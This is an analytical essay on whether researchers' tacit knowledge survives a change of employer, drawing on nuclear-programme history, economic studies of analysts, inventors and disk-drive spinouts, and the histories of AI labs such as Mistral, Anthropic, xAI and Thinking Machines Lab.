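Dobson and Selden did not build anything. Their report had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but it assumed that the country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops for making components. The British and Soviet teams had lost much of their time to manufacturing, which the experiment did not test. Frank's verdict was also a prediction, though probably a reliable one, since judging whether a simple bomb would go off at all takes less precision than predicting the exact power of an advanced one.

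The arrangement for tests helped Dobson and Selden more than it might appear. Instead of running tests themselves, they got clean answers from some of the most experienced designers in the world, so they still relied on experts, though not as teachers. A real beginner has to build the apparatus, run the test and then decide whether a bad result means a bad idea or a botched experiment. The Glasgow physicists who tried to repeat the Russian sapphire measurements had been stuck on that last step.

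Frank didn't think just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. That is less restrictive than he implied, since a quarter of all such physicists is a lot of people. A more serious limitation is that Livermore ran no second team with a veteran on it, so nobody knows how much time a veteran would have saved. Outsiders also can't check the quality of the design, because the censors removed most of it, along with the conclusions and the reading list.

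Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a first bomb design needs inside knowledge. But Dobson told an interviewer that the team's "big advantage" was that "we knew it could work". Iraq had that advantage too and still failed, though it was attempting a more compact weapon and had no lab like Livermore to answer its questions.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing the fissile material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. One way to produce it is with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the much more common kind. The wartime American project tried centrifuges but could not make them reliable. If inexperienced teams later managed it, that would be stronger evidence than a paper design,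 because they would have had to make real machines work.

R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every country could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Summaries of his findings give slightly different counts, both about two-thirds of the programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14 countries that succeeded with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen out of twenty that had no outside help.

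The teams could be small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, mostly because it used a different, far more cumbersome process on a much larger scale. Kemp thought a small centrifuge plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars or more.

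Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites Kemp's estimate that home-grown programmes took an average of two years to complete a simple design. Pakistan took six, although it had stolen plans. A. Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and copied its centrifuge blueprints before going home. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own in favour of the stolen one. But the plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they were for a model that Urenco had already abandoned. They also did not explain why Urenco's designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions.

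The comparison shows that documents from a leading organization don't guarantee speed, but it doesn't show that the blueprints delayed Pakistan by four years. Pakistan copied a more complicated machine than the ones other countries finished in two years. Montgomery also points out that the countries that seek help are often those least able to use it, so Pakistan might have been slow even without the blueprints.

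Kemp concluded that technology had stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should rely less on export controls and pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. He did not want to abolish the controls, because they still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges, and a country that can't buy parts has to spend time finding its own mistakes. Acton's account gives more reason to keep them. Nearly every country may have been able to develop centrifuges on its own, but several of those that caused the most concern did not. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with technology illicitly taken from Urenco. Many of the countries Kemp counts as having succeeded independently, such as Italy and Sweden, never went on to build weapons.

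Kemp did find one lasting barrier, which is not knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya failed for this reason, and Iraq may have too. Much of this know-how is team knowledge, but a country can acquire it in almost any advanced industry.

The history of the basic centrifuge also complicates the claim that these programmes succeeded alone. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe helped make the machine reliable while a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. Wood and colleagues recount that this work led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and the Urenco countries. Zippe also wrote a report in 1960, and Carrigan says that its specifications helped Iraq's scientists decades later. Zippe brought the know-how out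 of a secret programme, and once he had written much of it down, others could use it without meeting him.

### Where new nuclear states found their people

Carrigan found that countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. But they sent many of their first generation of nuclear scientists abroad to train. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan sees the same pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

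Tacit knowledge was therefore crossing borders all along, mostly through people who trained abroad and went home. The British laser builders had learned in much the same way. Most of the training covered civilian technology, so the visitors gained general nuclear skills but had to work out for themselves how to build the weapon.

Iraq was an exception. It began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. By January 1991 it had built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco centrifuge. This is better evidence for the value of experienced people than anything in Pakistan's history, though the engineers may have brought documents and contacts as well as skill. Iran's case is less clear. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency claimed an outside expert had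 helped, and that other sources named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a Soviet weapons institute. Danilenko denies helping the nuclear programme and says his work had nothing to do with weapons.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 produced fewer such cases than expected. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to anyone who wanted a bomb. Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) found that few had done so, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for work as traders and handymen. In 2007 Carrigan wrote that the feared exodus had still not happened, although many former Soviet scientists had moved to the West.

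Carrigan infers from this that new nuclear states look for their workforce at home. That may be right, but the scientists also had reasons to stay away. The United States was paying some senior scientists to do peaceful research, and most respondents to Ball and Gerber's survey in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad, though a small but significant minority were willing to work for a rogue state. Secret help is also easy to miss, especially if it comes from someone other than a scientist. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), writing for RAND, warned that skilled technicians, retirees and support staff were a risk too.

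The lack of an exodus is therefore weak evidence about how useful these people would have been. It is even weaker evidence about what researchers would do if a government closed their AI company, because their new employers would be legal businesses offering high salaries.

### How much of the tacit knowledge argument survives

Dobson and Selden had to reinvent the bomb, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted, but it took only three person-years. By the 1960s, a good physicist with a library, a computer and someone to answer questions about tests could reinvent the basic design with little work. Frank, who ran the project's paperwork, still thought experience had value. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

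The newcomers had no experience of bombs or centrifuges, but they or their colleagues had plenty in neighbouring fields. Dennis points out that many American physicists of the 1930s had grown up building amateur radios, which taught them to solder, trace faults and read circuit diagrams before they entered a laboratory. According to Kemp, engineering tools that were state of the art in the 1950s later became commonplace. Beginners have less to learn as ordinary industry improves.

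Experience seems to matter more for advanced devices. The quick successes Kemp describes were with the simplest centrifuges. Dobson and Selden thought their atomic bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees, though, had trusted their calculations more for the hydrogen part of a weapon, perhaps because earlier tests had corrected their computer codes.

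Finally, the newcomers had a fixed target. Kemp attributed their success to the technology remaining static while countries grew more capable. Dobson and Selden were trying to match a bomb that was already about twenty years old. The AI equivalent would be a new team with enough compute using published papers to rebuild a model from several years ago, which is much easier than reaching the current frontier. The closest nuclear parallel to reaching the frontier is Livermore in its early days, when a mostly inexperienced staff tried to improve on Los Alamos and failed several times before succeeding.

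## Economic studies of experts who change employers

There were few nuclear programmes, and they differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much time experienced people saved. Economists have studied a similar question in ordinary workplaces by measuring how much of an expert's performance survives a change of employer. Their studies often have thousands of cases and a comparison group, but none concerns AI.

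The part of an expert's performance that survives a change of employer is portable. The rest is firm-specific, because it depends on the old employer's equipment, procedures, reputation or staff. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, also distinguish team-specific capital, the skills and experience that are useful only with particular colleagues. Researchers lose this capital if they resign alone but keep it if they resign as a team.

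Many professionals assume they can take nearly everything that makes them successful to a new employer. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, describes the belief that a star at Goldman Sachs could cross the street to Morgan Stanley "without missing a beat". This is close to true in some trades. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* gives the examples of hair stylists and restaurant chefs, who take their customers with them as well as their skill.

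### German science after the dismissals and the bombing

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and some others, from German universities and later from Austrian ones. During the war, Allied bombing wrecked many university buildings and the equipment in them. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these two events to compare the value of people with the value of physical capital. Both kinds of loss varied widely between science departments and had little to do with how promising a department's research was, so the departments that lost little show roughly what would have happened to the others without the losses.

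Losing 10 per cent of its scientists to the dismissals lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital to the bombing lowered it by about 0.05. Departments eventually recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted. Losing star scientists did the most damage.

These figures describe the universities, not the people who left them. A physicist who emigrated and never did good work again left the same gap as one who flourished abroad. So Waldinger's result shows that good scientists are hard to replace, but it can't show how much of their ability they took with them. The effect of losing a tenth of a resource is also a poor guide to the effect of losing all of it. A physics department with a few ruined rooms could share the rest, whereas an AI company barred from frontier work would have no chips to train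 on, however good its staff.

The comparison applies to AI only if chips are about as easy to replace as a bombed laboratory was in the 1940s. Much of modern science relies on equipment that is harder to replace, such as particle accelerators. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a large and lasting fall in output. AI chips are somewhere in between. Manufacturers mass-produce them, so a company with enough money and a willing supplier can replace them, unlike an instrument that a scientist spent years building. But a frontier model needs so many chips that few companies could replace them quickly.

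### Star analysts at a new bank

Stock analysts at investment banks study companies and advise investors which shares to buy. They seem to carry their tools in their heads, so if anyone's performance is portable, theirs should be. *Can They Take It With Them?*, by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, follows star analysts who switched employers. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda used data from 1988 to 1996. A companion study of analysts who started their own firms used the "All-America" rankings in the magazine *Institutional Investor* to identify stars. According to IESE Business School, nine issues of the rankings listed 3,408 analysts at the 24 leading American investment banks.

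Star analysts who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was sharpest for those who moved to a weaker firm or moved alone, but lasted only two years for those who moved between firms of equal strength. Analysts who joined a stronger firm or brought colleagues along had no significant decline.

Part of the average decline might have happened even if the analysts had stayed, because people become stars after a run of good years that is partly luck, and luck tends not to last. That can't easily explain why the destination mattered so much, since analysts who moved to stronger firms should have run out of luck as often as those who moved to weaker ones. Selection is a bigger concern, because strong firms can choose whom they hire, and an analyst whose colleagues are willing to follow may be a better analyst, or at least a better manager,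 than one who leaves alone. The rankings are also an imperfect measure of skill, because they come from a poll of investors, and a bank with a large sales force can make its analysts better known.

Judging by share prices, investors seem to have had doubts about hiring stars. They reacted worse when a firm hired a star from a stronger competitor than when it hired from an equal or weaker one. This is only indirect evidence about the stars' performance, since a firm can lose money on a productive recruit by paying too much.

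If AI researchers are like analysts, a team that leaves one leading laboratory for another should lose little, and a researcher who goes alone to a company with few chips should lose a lot. Meta's resources were closer to the first case, since it already had large data centres when it recruited from its rivals. The destination probably matters more in AI, because an analyst at a weak bank can still write a good report, but a researcher without enough compute can't train a frontier model. Two years seems a long time, though, for an AI researcher to settle in at a similar laboratory, where much of the software and hardware would be familiar. If it did take that long, the researcher's knowledge of the old laboratory's methods would be badly out of date by the end.

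### What inventors lose when a partner dies

The analysts chose to move, and some chose to bring their teams. Jaravel and colleagues avoided this self-selection by studying collaborations that ended in a death. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then followed everyone who had ever shared a patent with an inventor in either group, 27,500 people in all. The two groups of co-inventors had similar trends until the year of the death and diverged afterward.

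Eight years after an inventor's death, their co-inventors earned about 4 per cent less than the comparison group and had 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by later citations. This is a large effect, given that at least half of the pairs had only one patent in common. Jaravel and colleagues also studied people more distantly connected to the dead inventor.

| Relation to the dead inventor | Number followed after a real death | Effect on their own careers |
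|---|---|---|
| Had shared a patent | 14,150 | Lasting fall in earnings and patents |
| Worked for the same employer but had never shared a patent | 13,828 | No fall, and slightly more patents |
| Had shared a patent only with one of the inventor's partners | 11,264 | No significant effect |

The loss was therefore specific to the partnership, not the firm. It also appeared when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company, so it didn't depend on a shared employer. Most of it was joint work that never happened. Inventors whose partner had died applied for about 9 per cent fewer patents overall, but only about 3 per cent fewer excluding patents shared with that partner. The smaller fall suggests that they had also been learning things from the partner that they used in other projects.

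Jaravel and colleagues found much more support for the idea that partnerships are valuable because two people have learned to work together than for the idea that they happened to suit each other. Inventors with many similar specialists around them found new partners faster, but they lost just as much as other inventors. The loss also grew by a roughly constant amount for each year since the pair's first joint patent application, and four extra years added about as much as the average loss. A new employer would therefore find it hard to make up for a missing partner by hiring an equally talented stranger.

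Doctors show a similar effect, and their outcomes are easier to judge than patents. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied two heart procedures using insurance claims from Medicare, the American public programme mainly for older people. Patients were 10 to 14 per cent less likely to die within 30 days when the doctor who performed the procedure had one standard deviation more experience of working with the doctors who cared for them afterwards.

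Inventors suffered most when the partner who died had earned more than they did, and less when the partner had earned about the same. There was no clear effect when the partner had earned less. The deaths of star inventors, whose patents were in the top 2 per cent by citations, did much more harm than the average death. Counting a laboratory's staff may therefore greatly understate how much its most accomplished people are worth to the colleagues who work with them directly.

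Other coworkers may still matter, even though the table shows no measurable harm when one of them died. Jaravel and colleagues point out that a firm can often replace a single coworker, which is enough to explain that result. Their data can't show what would happen if thirty people left in a week.

Applying the result to AI also assumes that partnerships work the same way in much larger groups. Most patent teams are small, often two or three people, while building a frontier model takes many groups with separate jobs. At an AI laboratory, some of what collaborators know about each other's work may also be written into code or shared records, where a replacement could find it. But judgement about an unstable training run, or about whether to trust a colleague's small experiment, seems like something people learn by working together.

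### Disk drive companies founded by leavers

Founders have more control over a new organization than recruits do, so they might transfer more of what they know. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) tested this in the disk drive industry between 1977 and 1997, when the technology was changing so fast that new, smaller drives kept opening up new markets. Of the 153 firms that entered, 40 were spinouts, founded by people who had worked for an existing disk drive firm the year before. Spinouts had two or three such founders on average, all of them senior, and at least one always came from engineering or operations.

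Agarwal and colleagues measured a firm's technological know-how by how much data its drives could store per square inch:

technological know-how = average, over all the sizes a firm sells, of (density of its best drive ÷ density of the best drive on the market in that size)

A firm with the best drive in every size it sold would score 1, and the average score was 0.44. Other things being equal, spinouts scored 0.14 higher than start-ups with no background in the industry. Established companies from other industries scored 0.13 lower than those start-ups, so experience of running a large business did not make up for not knowing about disk drives. Spinouts were also more likely to survive than any other kind of entrant.

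The spinouts did inherit something from their particular parent firms. One third of the spinouts from firms that had pioneered new drive sizes became pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8 per cent of those from other firms. Spinouts from technically stronger parents also made denser drives, but the connection was weak. If one parent scored 0.1 higher than another, its spinout scored about 0.015 higher on average. Having worked in the industry seems to have mattered more than having worked at its best firm.

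Only 4 of the 40 spinouts started with a lower score than their parents. This is weak evidence that two or three people can take nearly everything a firm knows, because the measure favors spinouts. A company that is the first to sell a new size also makes the best drive in that size, so it automatically scores 1, while a parent that sells several sizes has to compete in all of them. Technical know-how also doesn't explain all of the spinouts' success, since ventures backed by existing disk drive firms scored about as well on it but had no advantage in survival. The spinouts' founders may have been more able or determined, and investors may have trusted them because of where they had worked.

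Agarwal and colleagues conclude that founders transfer knowledge better than hired employees do. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they compared types of company and did not record which of the other entrants had hired experienced staff. Their account of why people left is more convincing. A firm was more likely to produce spinouts if it was strong in technology or at opening new markets, but firms strong in both were less likely to do so than the two strengths separately would suggest. Conner Peripherals, for example, was founded by employees of Seagate and Miniscribe after their employers decided not to sell a 3.5-inch drive they had developed. Spinouts brought all but one of the new drive sizes to market, even though an existing firm had developed the technology.

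So the typical successful group took an unwanted idea into a market its old employer had neglected. People who leave a laboratory to found an AI company are in a similar position if they pursue a method the laboratory has shelved. Building a better general-purpose model is much harder, because their old employer is trying to do the same thing with more chips. The disk drive result would apply there only if the founders could quickly raise enough money for comparable compute.

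### Moving people out of a closed laboratory

Analysts who left alone did badly for years, which suggests that the people and resources around them had mattered a lot. Inventors did not suffer when an ordinary coworker died. These findings are compatible because a death takes away one coworker, whom the firm can replace, while a person who changes employers loses all of them at once. A resignation can therefore hurt the leaver's performance more than the old employer's. A laboratory that loses one ordinary researcher may be hardly affected, and the company that hires that researcher may gain less than it hoped. Losing a star does more harm, at least to the people who work closely with them.

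The results for groups are more encouraging for a new employer. Team members can also keep working together across employers without anyone planning it. Jaravel and colleagues studied inventors who had applied for a patent together in 2002, looking at their other patents from the five years before and after. About 30 per cent of those patents included at least one other member of the 2002 team, as did 22 per cent of those that belonged to a different owner, usually another employer.

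How large a group would have to be in AI is harder to say. A few people could take a useful share of what mattered in patenting or disk drives, but three colleagues from one group at a frontier laboratory could not cover most of the work. This would matter less if they joined another large laboratory, which already has people for the rest, than if they started a company. None of the four studies followed a group of dozens or hundreds, which is how many people could be looking for jobs if a leading AI company closed.

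A closure would also differ from ordinary resignations because the old employer would no longer be there to learn from. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied what happened to the knowledge of innovative disk drive firms after they left the industry. They found that other companies were much better at reproducing a firm's knowledge if they could use the firm itself as a template. The British laser builders had similarly relied on telephoning or visiting a laboratory with a working laser. Researchers from a closed AI company could still telephone each other, but they could not look at how the old system ran or ask someone who was still running it.

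## Companies founded by people who left a leading laboratory

Most founders of AI spinouts tried to compete directly with their old employers, which the disk drive founders had usually avoided. The results range from Anthropic, whose models are at the frontier, to Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing in more than two years. All of these companies started with experienced people, but they differed greatly in how much compute they had and how soon they got it.

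### Mistral's first four months

Six people founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. The three technical founders were Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. In an interview for McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch said he had spent two and a half years working on language models at Google DeepMind while the other two were at Meta. The three had known each other for ten years, since they were students.

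Their earlier work suited the new company well. Mensch had helped write the DeepMind paper that corrected OpenAI's scaling laws, so he knew a lot about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in February 2023. The LLaMA team trained small models on far more data than the DeepMind formula recommends, because a small model takes less compute to run once trained. Lample and Lacroix had also used language models to prove theorems.

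Mensch described Mistral's first months to the investor Elad Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. The founders had noticed that many developers were using Meta's smallest LLaMA model, which had 7 billion parameters, or weights, and thought they could make a much better model of the same size. They started with no GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and eventually trained on about 500. They collected the data and wrote the training code from scratch. The company released Mistral 7B about four months after its founding. Mensch said the staff had taken few holidays, and he credited squads of about five people, each working on one job such as data or pretraining.

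This is good evidence that a small, experienced team can quickly replace the code and data it left behind. It is less clear how much of the team's knowledge was secret. DeepMind and Meta had both published papers on the work, and Meta's listed its data sources and main training settings. Much of the basic training software was also free to download. The founders' advantage was that they had already used the published methods and knew where they went wrong.

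The most valuable unpublished knowledge was probably about data. According to The Economist's *Meet the French start up hoping to take on OpenAI*, Mensch would not say how Mistral prepared its training data, because that was its competitive advantage. Industry insiders told the magazine that the company was very good at filtering out repetitive or nonsensical text. The founders have not said whether Mistral's researchers learned to do this at Meta or DeepMind or worked it out at Mistral.

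Mistral also drew on more than its three founders' experience. By January 2024, it had hired over half of the team behind LLaMA, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Mistral is therefore partly a case of a group moving together, which the studies of stock analysts and inventors suggest should go better than hiring people who haven't worked together.

### Competence came quickly, the frontier did not

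Mistral 7B was an excellent small model, scoring about 60 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 2, released two months earlier, scored about 44 per cent at the same size and 56 per cent at nearly twice the size. But the largest Llama 2 scored 69 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months before Mistral 7B, scored 86 per cent.

Mistral's founders were not trying to match GPT-4 at that point and did not have the chips to do it. Five hundred of the best GPUs then on sale, running at normal efficiency for the whole four months, would have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4's training are about ten times that. The actual gap was wider, because Mistral spent part of the four months acquiring the chips.

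Mistral probably came closest to the frontier in February 2024, when it released Mistral Large. The Economist judged that the model nearly rivalled GPT-4 in important respects such as reasoning, and reported that it had cost much less than the $100 million OpenAI had apparently spent. Mistral had only 25 employees but had raised €490 million. Mistral Large still trailed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier and finished training about seven months before that.

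The Economist counted Mistral's technical founders among "the 100 or so people worldwide" who really knew how to train cutting-edge models, but gave no source for the number. An investor in Mistral gave the magazine a different explanation, that a second mover benefits from everything OpenAI and others have already done. Mensch told Gil that two years earlier, developers had needed a lot of human feedback to train a good assistant, but models had since become good enough to do some of that work themselves, which made it easier for new companies to enter.

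Mistral then fell behind, even though it had more money and experience than before. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 GPUs, and claimed only that the model matched the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its next flagship came out in October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing, a narrower claim than being at the frontier.

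Independent scores support the narrower claim at best. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page of test results from late November 2026, gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 on an index that combines nine difficult tests, well above Mistral Medium 3.5's score of 5. But a small model from Thinking Machines Lab, a company almost two years younger than Mistral, had scored 31 earlier that month. At least one Chinese open-weight model ranked higher still, and the leading companies' closed models were ahead of all of them.

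Mistral's founders knew enough to build a good model in four months, but after three and a half years the company has not reached the frontier. The most obvious reason is a lack of compute. xAI built a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in 2024. More than a year later, Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000. Mistral also has different priorities from its rivals. Mensch told Gil that the company had worked on efficiency first and raised the money to scale up afterwards, and many of its customers want a model they can run on their own machines.

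### Anthropic, which did reach the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, then the most capable language model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the research on scaling laws. The group also included Daniela Amodei, who had managed safety and policy teams, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. They had worked together on GPT-3, so they took an unusually large share of OpenAI's team knowledge with them.

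Anthropic's founders needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI, their old employer. Anthropic finished training its first model, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day, and it was clearly better. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

By then investors had given or promised the company more than $7 billion. It had raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, and most of the rest came from Amazon and Google, which also rented it chips. The founders' reputation helped attract this money, which paid for compute and hundreds of new staff. Nobody knows how far the same people would have got with only the first $124 million.

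The founders probably did not catch up by remembering OpenAI's secrets. Epoch AI estimates that compute needs fall sixfold each year. At that rate, a team still using the methods of late 2020 would have needed more than 200 times as much compute as its rivals by early 2024. Judgement about which experiments to run and whom to hire stays useful for longer. It may also have helped that the founders already trusted one another's work, because they could start improving their methods at once.

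They also left when frontier models were cheaper to train. Outsiders have estimated that the computing for GPT-3's training run cost about $5 million, so Anthropic's first funding round could have paid for roughly 25 such runs. Mistral's first round, €105 million, was about what it cost to train GPT-4. A company founded in 2021 could therefore gain experience training near-frontier models almost from the start, and increase its spending as those models became more expensive. Founders who leave today may know just as much, but they have to raise far more before they can train a model near the frontier.

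In November 2026 Anthropic was still at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad measure of capability and was three points behind on another. Because the founders had left OpenAI nearly six years earlier, these results are mostly evidence about what Anthropic had built since.

### xAI, which had experienced recruits and enormous compute

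Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. Musk had helped found OpenAI but was not a researcher, so he recruited eleven co-founders, mostly from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Some had worked together before, but as a group they had much less shared history than Anthropic's founders had.

xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, eight months after Musk registered the company and four months after he announced it. In xAI's own tests, Grok-1 was better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but well short of GPT-4. xAI therefore took about as long as Mistral to build a competent model.

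In 2024 xAI raised $12 billion and filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in about four months, then began doubling the number. It trained Grok 3 there with about ten times the compute of Grok 2. On its release in February 2025, Grok 3 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. xAI had reached the frontier in under two years, though competitors passed it within weeks.

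xAI and Mistral are useful to compare because both began in the spring of 2023 with people from similar laboratories. Mistral's team had known each other longer and was arguably more efficient, but xAI, which had far more chips, was the one that reached the frontier. The comparison is imperfect because xAI also hired many more people and Musk wanted the most capable model regardless of cost. Still, it is hard to explain the difference by what the founders knew.

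By the middle of February 2026, six of the twelve founders had left, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI. If the company's ability had depended mainly on knowledge in the founders' heads, its models should have fallen behind soon afterwards. The available evidence is thin but doesn't point that way. On a ranking of web applications from July 2026, in which people compared the results without knowing which model had made them, Grok 4.5 scored 1271. That was slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1260, and below three Anthropic models and one Chinese model. The test covers a single kind of work, and xAI may have slipped on others. By 2026 the founders had also had nearly three years to teach their colleagues and write things down, so their departures would have done much more damage in the first few months. (xAI has also accused former employees of taking its secrets to competitors,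 which is a matter for the courts.)

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It opened with about 30 people, roughly two-thirds of them from OpenAI. The OpenAI group included John Schulman, who had led much of the post-training work behind ChatGPT, and Barret Zoph, a former vice-president of research.

*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company raised about $2 billion in July 2025, then Silicon Valley's largest first funding round, at a valuation of about $12 billion. But by January 2026 its only product was Tinker, a service that lets developers adapt other companies' open-weight models.

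Thinking Machines Lab had begun to lose people. Andrew Tulloch, whom many considered a co-founder, went to Meta late in 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and two more researchers left the same week. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the main draw was OpenAI's "insane packages", though some staff had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan. Kahn and Goldman suggest that limited access to chips may have played a part. Suppliers serve established companies first because they buy so many GPUs. A new company that gets its know-how by hiring can lose it when competitors hire those people away, and its competitors can afford to pay more.

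Thinking Machines released its first general-purpose model in July 2026, about 17 months after it opened. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company presents it as a good base for customers to adapt. On the same ranking of web applications that included Grok 4.5, Inkling scored 1257, compared with 1333 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. If these scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Inkling's application to the leader's about 39% of the time. That is a respectable result for a first attempt, although Inkling may be better at web applications than at most other tasks.

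The company has published enough to allow a rough estimate of the compute it used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each parameter a model uses at a time and each token (a small piece of text or other data) it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is around half of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. The figure for Inkling excludes post-training and earlier experiments, so the real total was higher. Still, a company with some of the most experienced staff in the field seems to have pretrained its first model with less compute than a frontier model took four years earlier. Inkling is far more capable than GPT-4 because its methods are better, but a frontier company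 with the same methods and many more chips would have a better model.

The company's models have improved quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that Inkling 2 Small, announced on 6 November, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 13 for the first-generation small model. On the rankings at the time, it would be the best open-weight model from outside China. The company made this progress after losing several senior founders, so they cannot have been indispensable, though it might have moved faster with them.

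Murati is also buying much more compute. According to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), Thinking Machines has agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027, an amount that only the largest AI laboratories had come near. If it then reaches the frontier, its history will look a lot like Anthropic's, whose founders also took a few years to catch up after leaving. So far, its staff have produced much less than its first valuation implied.

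### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and had worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the boom in deep learning. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and the investor Daniel Gross. They raised $1 billion within three months, at a valuation of $5 billion. Gross later left for Meta.

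FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or research paper in 29 months. In August an SSI investor said a model would arrive within days, but none did. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's staff at over 50 and its funding at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia.

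At SSI's launch, its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024), so the lack of a product doesn't mean that the research has failed. But without a product, outsiders can't use SSI as evidence that great researchers can reach the frontier with modest compute. Nvidia examined some of the research before it invested in July 2026, which is mildly encouraging, but Nvidia also expects SSI to buy a lot of its chips.

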